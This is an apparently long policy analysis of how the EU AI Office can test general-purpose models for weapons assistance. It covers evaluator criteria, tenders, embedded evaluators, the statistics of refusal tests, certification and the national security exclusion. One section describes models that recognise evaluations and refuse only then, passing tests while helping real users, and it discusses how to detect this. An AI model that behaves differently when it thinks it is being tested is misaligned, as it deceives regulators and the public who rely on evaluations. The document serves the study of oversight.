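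ECO reports that Virkkunen calls outside testing an obligation for very capable models. The Commission bases this on the duty in Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which the Code of Practice spells out. But Article 55 doesn't mention outside testers, so a company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that it met the duty by testing the model thoroughly in-house.

In an online workshop on 15 July 2026, the Office presented a proposal for scoring these external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It had selected 20 organisations with experience of testing models or writing about how to govern them, and experts from 19 took part. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, an evaluator should know the field in question, have the skills to assess systemic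 risk, and be free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Testing for weapons assistance therefore requires both skill in breaking a chatbot's safeguards and the knowledge to judge whether its answers would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

Participants mostly welcomed the proposal but raised concerns and suggested clarifying parts of it, including the criteria for scoring financial and management independence. Those criteria are the hardest to apply when the provider pays for the evaluation. The Office described its replies as current views that may change as the field develops, so providers don't yet have a settled standard to meet.

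The scores could still affect whether the Office uses Article 92. If an evaluator with a low score had cleared a model, the Office might consider the provider's information insufficient and test the model itself.

### Building the means to test

In July 2025, more than a year before it could compel anyone, the Office invited bids for technical help with enforcement. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) put the budget at 9 million euros, from the EU's Digital Europe programme. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots. Five each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks. The sixth pays for software, cloud support and methods for running many kinds of test, especially those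 in which a model acts as an agent and carries out a task over many steps, which gives the Commission the beginnings of its own test environment.

The contractors for the five risk lots have similar tasks. They hold workshops with the Office to work out how a model might contribute to a catastrophe, which scenarios matter and where to set the thresholds. They build new tests that only the Commission can use and fit existing public tests into the same framework. They also write a standard procedure and a reporting template, so that results from different evaluations are comparable. They brief the Office on new models and incidents. On request, they do larger jobs, such as red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

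The thresholds may matter most, because the AI Act doesn't define how much help with a weapon is too much, and evaluators need a definition before they can grade a model's answers. The thresholds agreed in the workshops would be the closest thing the EU has to a technical definition of weapons assistance. They would still measure risk under the Act, and states negotiating a ban might choose different ones.

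FAR.AI, an American non-profit research organisation, leads the consortium for the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear lot. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026), it will give the Office threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models over three years. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models AI risk. As subcontractors, GovAI contributes expertise in threat modelling, Nemesys Insights in the weapons themselves, and Equistamp in building evaluations. A consortium around the French consultancy Capgemini works on cyber offence.

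The programme's budget is small. If the Commission split it evenly, each lot would get 1.5 million euros over three years, or half a million a year. That would pay for a handful of specialists, but uplift studies need many participants. The actual split may favour some lots, and the Commission can spend other money on evaluations, but a budget this small suggests the Office couldn't test every new model in depth.

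A contract under the tender also doesn't by itself make a firm an appointed expert. The Commission's own staff could test a model with the consortium's private questions. If the Commission wanted the contractors to run an Article 92 evaluation on its behalf, it would have to appoint them and assess their independence under Article 3.

Two other EU bodies have begun testing models without using Article 92. In October 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were both testing Chinese models. Because these models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, the research centre asked the developers for no special access and runs the models on its own secure computers. Its study, which also includes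 leading American and European systems, examines the models' abilities, shortcomings and risks. ENISA is testing a couple of the Chinese models and already has access to advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

These tests fall short of a check for weapons assistance. A Commission official told Politico that safety and security were not the main focus of the research centre's work. The testing platform the two bodies are building, due by the end of 2026, will let sectors such as energy, finance and health try out AI tools on mock networks. That is more useful for defending a power grid than for finding out what a model would tell someone planning a poisoning. But the work provides the Commission with staff who can run large models on secure machines, and it would need them if it ever demanded a provider's weights.

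Open-weight models are easier for the Office to test, because evaluators can download the model, work without the provider watching, and remove the safeguards themselves. They should remove them, because any user could do the same, and testing the model as released would underestimate the danger. If the test showed that the model was dangerous, however, an order to withdraw it would not reach the copies that people had already downloaded.

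### Evaluators inside the laboratory

An Article 92 evaluation covers the model named in the decision for as long as the test lasts. Embedded evaluation instead places outsiders in the laboratory for months. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, of 27 November 2026, defines this as giving qualified independent evaluators employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The Office plans to hold a workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027.

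Embedded evaluators would be useful for detecting weapons assistance because they could work inside the developer in the months before release, while it is still testing the model. They could check whether the training data covered the relevant science, and whether incident records showed that anyone had already got prohibited help from the model. They could also notice a model that the company used only internally, which Article 92 might never reach.

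Much remains undecided. In its list of questions for the workshop, the Commission asks whether evaluators should see internal-only models, training data and logs, whether they should stay permanently or come periodically, and who would settle a dispute over widening their task. It also asks when a provider could redact or delay a report, and whether the report should state if the missing passages affect its conclusions. The Office raises cooling-off periods and rotation because evaluators who spend months in a company may come to see things as its staff do. It also mentions that a regulator such as itself could grade the evaluators.

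Hungary wants to go further. In an informal paper of October 2026, it proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who could join while a company was still developing and testing a model. They would assess the risks and could, if necessary, slow or stop development of a model they judged dangerous, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). The Hungarian technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, argued before a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that the paper would make independent evaluators mandatory in frontier laboratories. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* adds that the evaluators would be vetted in advance and hold security clearances, and that Hungary also wants national contact points for cases in which a company loses control of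 a model.

A power to halt training would be far stronger than any the Office has. Article 93 lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market, but not halt a training run in California. The EU would need new legislation, and American developers would have to accept European inspectors with a right to stop their work. Security clearances would help evaluators handle dangerous material, but national security authorities usually grant them, so governments would also have a say in who could join the team.

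In a letter written before an EU summit on AI, Finland and Estonia asked for something less definite, an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models and their risks, Calea Europeană reports. They don't appear to have asked for a right to stop development.

### What 300 failures prove

Suppose the scientific panel has sent an alert about a model, and the Office has consulted the Board and obtained API access with the provider's safeguards on. Before testing, evaluators define prohibited help in writing, so that nobody can change the definition after seeing the answers. They then make 300 attempts to obtain such help, covering the kinds of request rated most serious in the risk model. Specialists grade each answer against the definition and find that none provides prohibited help.

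The true success rate could still be above zero despite this result. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a close approximation, which is 1 percent for 300 attempts.

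So if the model really gave prohibited help once in 100 attempts, the Office would see 300 straight failures only about 5 percent of the time. But a rate of one in 1,000 is entirely compatible with the result. A model with that rate would pass a test of 300 attempts about three times out of four:

| Attempts, all failed | 95 percent upper bound on the success rate | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.1 percent passes |
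|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10 percent | 97 percent |
| 300 | about 1 percent | 74 percent |
| 3,000 | about 0.1 percent | 5 percent |
| 30,000 | about 0.01 percent | practically zero |

Whether a 0.1 percent success rate is low enough depends on how many attempts people make. If malicious users made 100,000 attempts a year, that rate would mean 100 successes. Showing that the rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many test attempts. Software can run the tests quickly, but specialists who can recognise useful help are scarce, and many can't work on such material without a clearance.

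If the model gave weapons help once in 300 attempts, the result would depend on how the ban was written. Under a ban on any help at all, that one answer would be a violation, provided the graders had judged it correctly. If the ban tolerated a small rate, the Office would have to estimate the model's rate, and one success in 300 gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 1.6 percent. The drafters would have to choose between an absolute prohibition, which is easy to state but which no test can confirm a model respects, and a tolerated rate, which can be tested but is awkward to defend in public.

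The 1 percent bound also depends on the attempts being independent. Evaluators might write 30 questions and ask each one ten times. If the model gives nearly the same answer every time, they learn little more than they would from 30 attempts, and the bound is closer to 10 percent. Even with independent attempts, if graders miss one in five of the answers that contain real help, the bound on the true rate rises from 1 percent to 1.25 percent.

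More important, the bound covers only attempts like those the evaluators tried. Real attackers look for a method that works, then reuse it and share it, rather than picking methods at random. A phrasing that nobody had thought of at the time of the test might succeed half the time, and the 300 failed attempts would not reveal it. If the evaluators asked only single questions, their results also wouldn't cover help that builds up over a long conversation or comes from several models working together.

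The evaluators should also test the model with its safeguards off. If it still fails at the weapons tasks every time, even after they have trained it further on related material, a new way around the safeguards would probably not help an attacker much, because the model has little dangerous ability for them to block. If it succeeds, a pass with the safeguards on depends entirely on those safeguards, and the pass needs renewing whenever someone finds a new way around them or the provider changes the filter. A provider can update its model without any visible sign to users, so the Office would also have to record exactly which version it tested.

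Grading a model's answers can't always show whether the model makes an attack easier, since an answer may only repeat a textbook. An uplift study tests this directly by comparing people who use the model with people who don't, though it yields far fewer observations. Suppose that 30 people attempt a harmless stand-in task with the model and 30 others with only a search engine, and that 12 succeed with the model and 9 without it. The model seems to raise the success rate by 10 percentage points, but the 95 percent margin of error is about 24 points either way, so the real effect could be anything from a 14-point drop to a 34-point gain. A study of that size would detect only a very large effect, so a finding of "no significant uplift" would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

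### When the model can tell that it is being tested

These calculations assume that the model behaves in the test as it does in ordinary use, which may not be true. Test questions tend to be tidier than real ones, with a clear task and no history, and a capable model can notice the difference. If training has rewarded it for refusing when a prompt looks like a test, it may refuse the evaluators but help other users.

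In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and to clean their exhaust fully only then. An AI model can also behave differently when it recognises a test, without anyone having programmed it to. An honest provider may therefore ship such a model unknowingly, and questioning its staff wouldn't necessarily uncover the problem.

A model that recognises tests could badly mislead the Office. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives prohibited help in 5 percent of attempts when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it never recognised tests, the Office would almost certainly catch it within 300 attempts. If it recognised 90 percent of them, it would give prohibited help in only 0.5 percent of test attempts, and would pass, giving no such help in all 300, about 22 percent of the time. If it recognised 99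 percent, it would pass about 86 percent of the time. After a pass, the Office would report an upper bound of 1 percent, although the model's real rate was 5 percent. Adding more questions of the same kind would improve detection only slowly.

The evaluators have several ways to check whether a model is refusing because it recognises a test. They can make their prompts resemble real traffic, which is easier if the provider gives them samples of ordinary conversations with personal details removed. They can also leave obvious clues that it is a test in half of the prompts and remove them from the other half. If the model refuses much more often when the clues are there, it is probably reacting to the test. The power to inspect and modify the state of the system also helps, because researchers can search the model's internal computation for a pattern that goes with recognising a test, suppress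 it, and see whether the refusals continue.

None of these methods is conclusive. The search may miss the relevant pattern, and suppressing a pattern may damage the model so that it fails for other reasons. Evaluators also cannot be sure that their prompts look natural to the model, which was trained on far more text than any of them has read. Embedded evaluators might do better, since they could see how the provider trained the model and whether its refusals came mostly from examples written for tests. A careful report would describe the checks for test recognition separately from the 1 percent figure, because the evaluators have no sound way to include their remaining doubt in that figure.

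## Does a finding by the AI Office amount to a certificate?

A finding by the AI Office is not a certificate, because the AI Act does not empower the Office to certify general-purpose models. Even if a model passed a long and careful weapons test without a single failure, the Office would have no certificate to give the provider, a customer or another government. It can find an infringement, accept commitments from the provider or drop a case. These decisions matter to the provider, but none of them certifies to anyone else that the model meets a requirement.

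### Two different jobs

ISO/IEC 17000, the international standard that defines the terms used in conformity assessment, treats certification as a third party's statement that something has been shown to meet specified requirements. Certification therefore needs a written requirement, evidence, a decision and a statement that others can read. The applicant must supply the evidence and gets no certificate if the evidence is insufficient.

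A supervisor looks for infringements and has to prove them. If its evidence falls short, the company carries on as before. Suppose a model gives testers two doubtful answers about a toxin, and the specialists who grade them disagree about whether they would help anyone. A supervisor would probably have to drop the case, whereas a certifier would refuse the certificate until the provider had settled the doubt.

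In the *Tele2 Polska* case of 2011, the Court of Justice ruled that a national competition authority that finds no abuse may decide only that it has no grounds for action. It may not declare that the company complied with EU law, because that could stop the Commission from finding an infringement later. Competition law lets the Commission itself make such a declaration, but it has practically never used this power. The AI Act contains no equivalent power for general-purpose models.

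### Certificates for high-risk systems

The Act does provide certificates for some high-risk AI systems. Notified bodies issue them, which are independent testing organisations, often private companies, designated by a member state. Under Article 43, the maker of a biometric system, such as face recognition, needs a notified body unless it has fully applied the relevant European standards or specifications, in which case it may assess its own compliance. Makers of most other systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, always assess their own. If the AI is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, it goes through that product's existing approval procedure, which often involves a notified body.

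For a biometric system, the notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation, and can run its own tests. The certificate must identify the system, give the examination's conclusions and state any conditions on its validity. Article 44 limits it to four years for the listed uses and five for regulated products, and renewal requires a new assessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem in time.

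Other companies have duties that depend on this paperwork. An importer must check that the maker has carried out the right assessment and keep a copy of any certificate for ten years. Because the deadlines for high-risk systems have been postponed, few companies will need a certificate before December 2027.

A general-purpose model can be part of a certified product without being certified itself. For example, a hospital's diagnostic assistant might run on a commercial model and hold a valid certificate. That certificate would cover the assistant's medical purpose, but not the same model's answers to another customer's questions about nerve agents.

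### What the Office has instead

Five things come closest to a certificate for a general-purpose model. The table sets them beside the real one.

| | What it means | Publication | Who may rely on it | How long it holds, and what can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notified-body certificate (high-risk systems only) | The system meets the Act's requirements | The Act provides for certificate details in an EU database, partly closed to the public | The provider, importers, distributors, authorities | Four or five years at most; the notified body can suspend or withdraw it |
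| Adherence to the Code of Practice | The provider has promised to follow the Code | The Commission lists the signatories; most of their reports stay confidential | The provider, as a way to show compliance | No end date; the Commission can find a breach at any time |
| Compliance with a harmonised standard | The law presumes compliance, as far as the standard covers the duty | The Official Journal lists the standard, not the companies that follow it | The provider | As long as the listing stands; the Commission can disprove compliance or withdraw the listing |
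| Commitments decision | The Commission sees no further grounds for action, given the promises | No duty to publish | The provider | No end date in the Act; the Commission can act if the provider breaks its promises |
| Decision closing proceedings | The Commission sees no grounds for a fine | No duty to publish | The provider | No end date; the Commission can reopen the case |
| Silence after an evaluation | Nothing definite | Nothing to publish | Nobody | The Commission can act at any time, within the time limits on fines |

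### The Code of Practice and harmonised standards

A provider that signs the Code makes a statement about itself, and the Commission adds its name to a public list without first checking the model. The official finding that the Code is adequate applied to the text, not to any company. The Code states in its objectives that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

Articles 53 and 55 of the Act let providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but they reserve the presumption of compliance for the standard. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, therefore overstates the effect of signing a code by describing it as a way to create a "presumption of compliance". A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request and the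 Commission then lists in the Official Journal. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply, and the Commission has to show that it infringed the Act anyway. No harmonised standard is known to cover general-purpose models yet.

Even with such a standard, no one would certify compliance. The provider would decide for itself that it met the standard, and the Commission might not check until years later. A public standard for weapons assistance could also hardly include the test questions, since some of them are dangerous, so it would probably describe how to run a test but leave out what the model must not answer.

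Martino Lena's main criticism concerns who decides how much risk is acceptable. Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory describes levels of risk, sets criteria for accepting them, and releases a model only if it meets those criteria. The signatory must justify the criteria to the Office but has wide discretion over what counts as adequate justification. A company could therefore fully keep its promise while using a standard that a competitor would consider too loose.

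She takes an example from OpenAI's published safety documentation for its model GPT-6 Astra. In tests of what it was able to do, the model sometimes refused a task. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. That is the cautious choice, because it overstates the danger if the assumption is wrong. But the rules do not require OpenAI to make that choice, or to present it as a choice. If another company counted refusals as failures, its model would look less dangerous even if it behaved the same way. This would mislead a buyer who compared the two reports, and a state checking compliance with a ban.

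The Commission can still judge the criteria. A company cannot reduce its duties under Article 55 by writing itself an easy test. The Office can demand the reasoning behind a criterion, evaluate the model with its own questions, and seek a fine if the criterion was too weak to meet the duty. The Code requires a justification, which gives the Office specific reasoning to challenge. The Office's contractors are also working out thresholds for weapons risks, which would give it a standard of its own.

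This reply works for supervision but less well for certification, because the Office would be judging each company's criteria after the fact, and outsiders would not know in advance what a model had to do to pass. Martino Lena doubts that regulators can set fixed safety standards while the technology moves so fast. She proposes that the Office instead keep a public list of the points in a model's development where a provider has to make a judgment. Each provider would record what it decided at each point. Outsiders could then see that one company counts refusals as successes and another does not, and could compare the companies' claims even though nobody had certified them.

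### Commitments, closures and silence

A commitments decision under Article 93(3) is less of an assurance of safety than it sounds. In declaring that there are "no further grounds for action", the Commission states what it intends to do, but not whether the model was dangerous before the provider made its commitments or is safe now.

Outsiders can rely little on a commitments decision in competition law, which has a similar procedure. In *Gasorba* (2017), the Court of Justice held that national courts may still find an agreement unlawful after the Commission has accepted commitments about it. The courts must take the Commission's concerns into account and may treat them as initial evidence of an infringement. If EU judges read Article 93(3) the same way, a commitments decision would count against the provider more than for it.

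Neither Article 93 nor the procedural regulation requires the Commission to publish the commitments. The EU's competition rules and the Digital Services Act require it to publish commitments decisions made under them, with business secrets removed. The Commission could choose to publish under the AI Act too. It has good reason to, since customers could then report a broken commitment, but another state could not count on publication.

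A closing decision has an even narrower meaning, because under Article 6 of the European Commission's procedural regulation it means only that the Commission sees no grounds for a fine. The provider may have complied, but it may also have broken the rules without intent or negligence, too much time may have passed, or the evidence may have been too thin. The Commission need not say publicly which reason applied. If a downstream provider's complaint led to the case, the Commission must hear that company before closing it, so at least one outsider would learn that the case was ending.

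The Commission can reopen a closed case when the risks change. A closing decision can therefore lose its force on the day someone publishes a new way around a model's safeguards, without notice to anyone relying on it.

An evaluation can also end without any decision, because Article 6 applies only when the Commission has opened proceedings. The Commission need not announce a test, report its result or tell the public that it has finished. If it stays silent, outsiders cannot tell whether the Office tested the model and found nothing, found a problem and settled it privately, or never tested the model.

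The loss of information is large. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a clean result from a trusted test raised another state's confidence that a model respects a ban from 70 percent to about 96. If the Office instead tests one model in ten, without saying which, and announces only the failures, the state's confidence in a model with no announced failure rises only to about 72 percent. The tests are just as good, but the Office has not tested nine out of ten models.

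### Snabe's call for certification

On 30 November 2026, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, gave Commission President Ursula von der Leyen a blueprint called *Europe's Industrial AI Opportunity*. It proposes ten initiatives to spread AI through European industry and names four things that would speed them up: simpler rules, easier sharing of industrial data, targeted funding and certification.

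Accounts of the blueprint differ on what needs certifying. Key4biz's *AI industriale, presentato il piano di Snabe per l'Europa* reports a call for faster certification of models. StartupCafe, which relays the Commission's announcement, and IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026) mention certification of AI models but not its speed. Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China* refers to faster certification of AI systems, while Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) mentions only "faster certification". None explains who would certify or against which requirement.

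The choice between "models" and "systems" matters because the Act already provides certificates for some systems but none for general-purpose models. If the blueprint calls for *faster* certification, it most likely means approvals that already exist or are about to begin. Its priorities also suggest this, since they include healthcare, transport, advanced manufacturing and robotics, where a new product often needs an outside assessment before sale. Bracy reports in *The EU's push to lead in AI robotics gains steam* that von der Leyen wants European innovation to reach hospitals, factories and farms "in months, not years". A manufacturer waiting for a notified body to approve a surgical robot would welcome that, but it has little to do with whether a chatbot helps someone culture a pathogen.

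The "models" in question may also be specialised industrial ones. Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale* reports that Snabe wants Europe to invest in these rather than compete at any price with the more expensive American and Chinese models. A certificate for a model trained to control a production line can have a clear meaning, because the makers know what the model is for. The most advanced general-purpose models, which matter most for a weapons ban, have no such fixed purpose.

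Snabe also chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, the kind of industrial group that would gain from quicker approvals. Mediafax reports that the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry after non-governmental organisations complained about conflicts of interest, and that Snabe suspended several other roles, including a seat on an advisory board at Google Cloud. The blueprint is not binding, and anyone who cites it as support for certifying models against weapons assistance is probably reading too much into one word. Fakti.bg reports that the public consultation ends on 22 January 2027, and StartupCafe reports that the Commission will take stock in March.

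### Whether the Office should have a certificate to give

The main argument for a certificate is that it would help people who now have to guess whether a model complies. A hospital or bank that buys access to a model gets technical documentation from the provider, but few such buyers can judge a claim about weapons risk. Another government may not even get the documentation. A certificate would show both which requirement the model met, which version the certifier tested, and when.

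Certification would also change the provider's incentives. Under Article 92 the Office has to press for access, and a provider has reason to argue that the Office needs less of it. A company that wanted a certificate would have reason to open its model further, because the certifier could refuse to issue one until it did. This would save the Office much of the time it might otherwise spend arguing about access to weights and logs.

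But a certificate can create more trust than the testing behind it justifies. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, sold breast implants filled with unapproved industrial silicone while it held valid certificates from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. TÜV Rheinland had checked the company's quality system and design files, yet the fraud came to light only in 2010. Similarly, a model that passes 300 test attempts may still give prohibited help once in 1,000 (see the previous section), and few buyers who saw its certificate would keep that in mind.

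The implants also led to years of lawsuits over who should pay. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices, though it had to act on signs that something was wrong. National law still governed compensation. If the Commission itself certified a model, injured people could claim damages from the EU, but they would have the difficult task of showing a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect them. A private certifier would face ordinary lawsuits, and to protect itself it might attach so many conditions to its certificate that readers would learn very little from it.

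Models and the ways of attacking them also change after testing. If people discover an effective new way around a model's safeguards every four months on average, at random times, the chance that none has appeared is about 37 percent after four months and 5 percent after a year. Certificates for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III can last up to four years, which would be far too long for a model's safeguards. A certificate for those safeguards would need to expire within months or lapse as soon as a new attack succeeded, and the certifier would have to keep testing while it was valid.

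The EU has tried and abandoned a similar system in competition law. From 1962 until 2004, companies could notify their agreements to the Commission and ask it to confirm that the agreements complied. The Commission received far more requests than it could decide, and closed most of the files with informal "comfort letters", which did not bind national courts. An AI Office with a few specialists in each kind of weapon could end up doing the same. It would also have a conflict of interest, because finding an infringement in a model it had certified would expose its own mistake.

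These objections are strongest against a certificate of compliance, which is a claim about a model's future behaviour, and much weaker against a dated test report. Without releasing the questions, the Office could publish which version it tested, whether the safeguards were on or off, how many attempts it made, how many succeeded, and how it checked whether the model recognised the test. The AI Act does not provide for such a report, but it does not clearly forbid one either, as long as the Commission protects confidential information. Providers would probably dispute what that covers. Another state could draw its own conclusion from the figures instead of having to accept the Commission's opinion that the model was safe.

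## Can a supervisor of companies certify what a state does?

With its present powers, the AI Office could not certify that a state is complying with a ban on AI weapons assistance, because the AI Act puts duties on providers and a ban would put them on states. A state could break a ban by building a prohibited model in its own laboratories, by giving one to another government or an armed group, or by letting companies under its jurisdiction sell the prohibited help. The Office has powers only over providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, which governments rarely do.

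Even if the Office tested every model it can and found no breach, it would not have examined the places where a government would most likely hide one.

### What the Act leaves to the member states

The national security exclusion in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act leaves member states' competences over national security unaffected, whatever kind of body a state entrusts with the work. It also exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", and systems outside the EU market if their output is used in the EU only for those purposes. If a defence ministry acted on the advice of a military system running in another country, neither the ministry nor the system's maker would have duties under the Act.

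The Commission's original proposal excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", according to *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), a paper from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. The final text also excludes systems used for defence and national security, and the exclusion covers private firms as well as public bodies.

*Recital 24* of the EU AI Act explains why the Act excludes military, defence and national security uses. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. For military and defence activities, the recital adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework. A weapons ban would itself be public international law, so these reasons count against putting it in the AI Act but not against the ban itself.

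Lawyers can dispute how far the exclusion reaches. The two sentences that exclude military uses mention "AI systems" but not general-purpose models, so the Office could argue that a model stays within its powers even if an army is a customer. A member state would reply that the general rule protects its competences "in any event", and that an army uses a model only as part of a system. The Office would probably win for a model that companies can also buy and lose for a version that only the army has.

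The other dispute is whether the Act's national security exclusion can cover private contractors. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice held that the national security exception covers only what governments do without involving private firms. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou writes in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that the Act's exclusion arguably contradicts this case law, which ranks above a regulation, because it covers private entities too. If the Court agreed, a contractor that built AI for an intelligence service might have duties under the Act. But the case concerned rules that made telecoms companies retain and hand over their customers' data, and a state could argue that buying a model from a willing supplier is different. No court has yet decided the point for AI.

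The Act applies to uses for public security but not for national security, and terrorism can fall under either. The Court distinguishes the two by how serious and specific the threat is, a test that is hard to apply to a model in advance. The Act would probably apply if a police unit used a model to study how terrorists might make a toxin, but probably not if an intelligence service did the same work.

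Two more limits apply to everyone. Article 2 excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

### Five models

The limits of scope matter differently depending on who built the model and who uses it.

| Model | Could the AI Office inspect it? | What a clean result would show about the state |
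|---|---|---|
| A US company's model sold in the EU | Yes | Little about the United States, because Washington may use other versions |
| A French company's model | Yes, if the company sells it in the EU | That control of private providers works for this model; nothing about the French armed forces |
| An open-weight Chinese model | Yes, even if the developer refuses to help | That China did not let this developer publish a dangerous model; little else |
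| A model built for a member state's defence ministry | Almost certainly not | There would be no result |
| A model used only inside a laboratory | Disputed | Little about the state, and the model could change the next day |

The US company is the simplest case in law. A foreign provider must appoint a representative in the EU before it places its model on the market, and the Office could demand access to the model. If the model passed, the Office would know that the version sold in Europe gave no prohibited help in the test, but not what the company supplied to the US government. Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, reports that the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to remove safeguards against the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and that the company resisted. That dispute wasn't about chemical or biological weapons,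 but a government could also ask for a model with fewer safeguards in those fields than the public version has.

A clean result would also provide little evidence about American law, because the company might have built its safeguards to protect its reputation or to satisfy the EU. If a treaty required the United States to prevent its companies from giving weapons assistance, the US government could breach it by doing nothing, even if every American model on sale in Europe passed.

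The Office could run the same tests on the French company's model, and the result would count for more. The AI Act applies directly in France, so the Commission's supervision is part of how France controls its own companies. A clean result would be evidence that this control works for one model. If the company also supplied the French armed forces, the Office could still supervise the commercial version, but not the forces' use of the model.

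The Act, however, covers models that providers place on the market "in the Union". A French company that sold a model only to customers outside the Union would probably have no duties under it, even if all its staff and computers were in France. A weapons ban would almost certainly cover that company.

The Chinese model comes under the Act because the developer published it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a first upload to a public repository, for direct download in the EU, as placing a model on the market. The provider is the developer, not the site that hosts the files. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that an open licence wouldn't exempt a model with systemic risk. The Office can download the model and test it without the developer, as the Commission's science service already does with Chinese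 models.

If the Office found that a Chinese company's open-weight model readily gave weapons help, that would be strong evidence against China under a treaty that required states to prevent such releases. If the model passed, the Office would have learned only about one release by one developer. The Chinese military could still train the same weights further on weapons data, and nobody outside would see the result.

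The Act would not necessarily cover such altered copies even if they appeared in Europe. Under the guidelines of the European Commission (2025), a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The indicative threshold is using more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25. Someone who used 10^23 operations to strip out the safeguards and add knowledge of toxins would use one two-hundredth of that. Because the threshold is only indicative, the Office could still argue that the change in risk was significant, but falling so far below it would weaken the Office's case.

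### A model built for a defence ministry

Suppose a contractor trains a model for a member state's defence ministry and installs it on the ministry's own computers. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider can place a model on the market by copying it onto a customer's infrastructure, which would make the contractor a provider. But the guidelines also treat a body as the provider if it has a model developed on its behalf and places it on the market. The ministry could argue that it had the model developed but never placed it on any market, so the model has no provider.

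The ministry wouldn't need to win that argument, because it could rely on the national security exclusion. It could also invoke Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets a member state withhold information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. Euratom, the EU's nuclear treaty, similarly exempts material for defence purposes from its inspections. The Office could test the ministry's model only at the ministry's invitation, which a ministry with a prohibited model would not give.

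Models with both civilian and military uses are harder to classify. Under Recital 24, the Act covers a system marketed for both, but not an army's use of it for military purposes. It also doesn't cover an army's military use of a civilian system it has bought and adapted. If someone later uses a military system for civilian purposes, even temporarily, the Act covers that use.

People who follow military AI disagree about how well this works. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that even a brief civilian use brings a military system under the Act, and that procurement and certification rules already govern defence systems in practice. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi replied, in effect, that checking then is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected data or trained the model. For a weapons ban, Ajanovic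 has the better argument, because the ban would cover what the military system could do before anyone thought of a civilian use for it.

The EU doesn't follow its own military AI projects after they end either. Besliu lists two that the EU has financed through the European Defence Fund. FaRADAI, an 18 million euro project, develops AI for military settings with little data. EU-GUARDIAN, a 13.5 million euro project, automates the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. Neither is meant to help attackers. A Commission spokesperson said that the fund supports research and development in the defence industry "and does not go further than that". Besliu reports that no single EU institution has the authority to track the systems afterwards. If the Commission can't follow models that EU money helped to build, it could hardly certify a ministry's models.

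### A model that never leaves the laboratory

A developer may use a model internally for months before release, or never release it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. He also cites a report by METR, which evaluates AI models, that found the best internal models in early 2026 were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. He considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal models.

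His main argument that it does relies on Recital 97. The Act covers general-purpose models only once a provider places them on the market, but it covers AI *systems* once someone puts them into service, which includes a company's own use in the EU. According to the recital, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. A company's staff can do little with a model until someone connects it to files, tools and an interface, which makes it part of a system. On this reading, most internal use would bring the model under the Act.

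He adds that the opposite reading would be strange, because the Act would then cover a company's internal use of a weak, specialised system but not its internal use of the most capable general-purpose models, which carry more risk.

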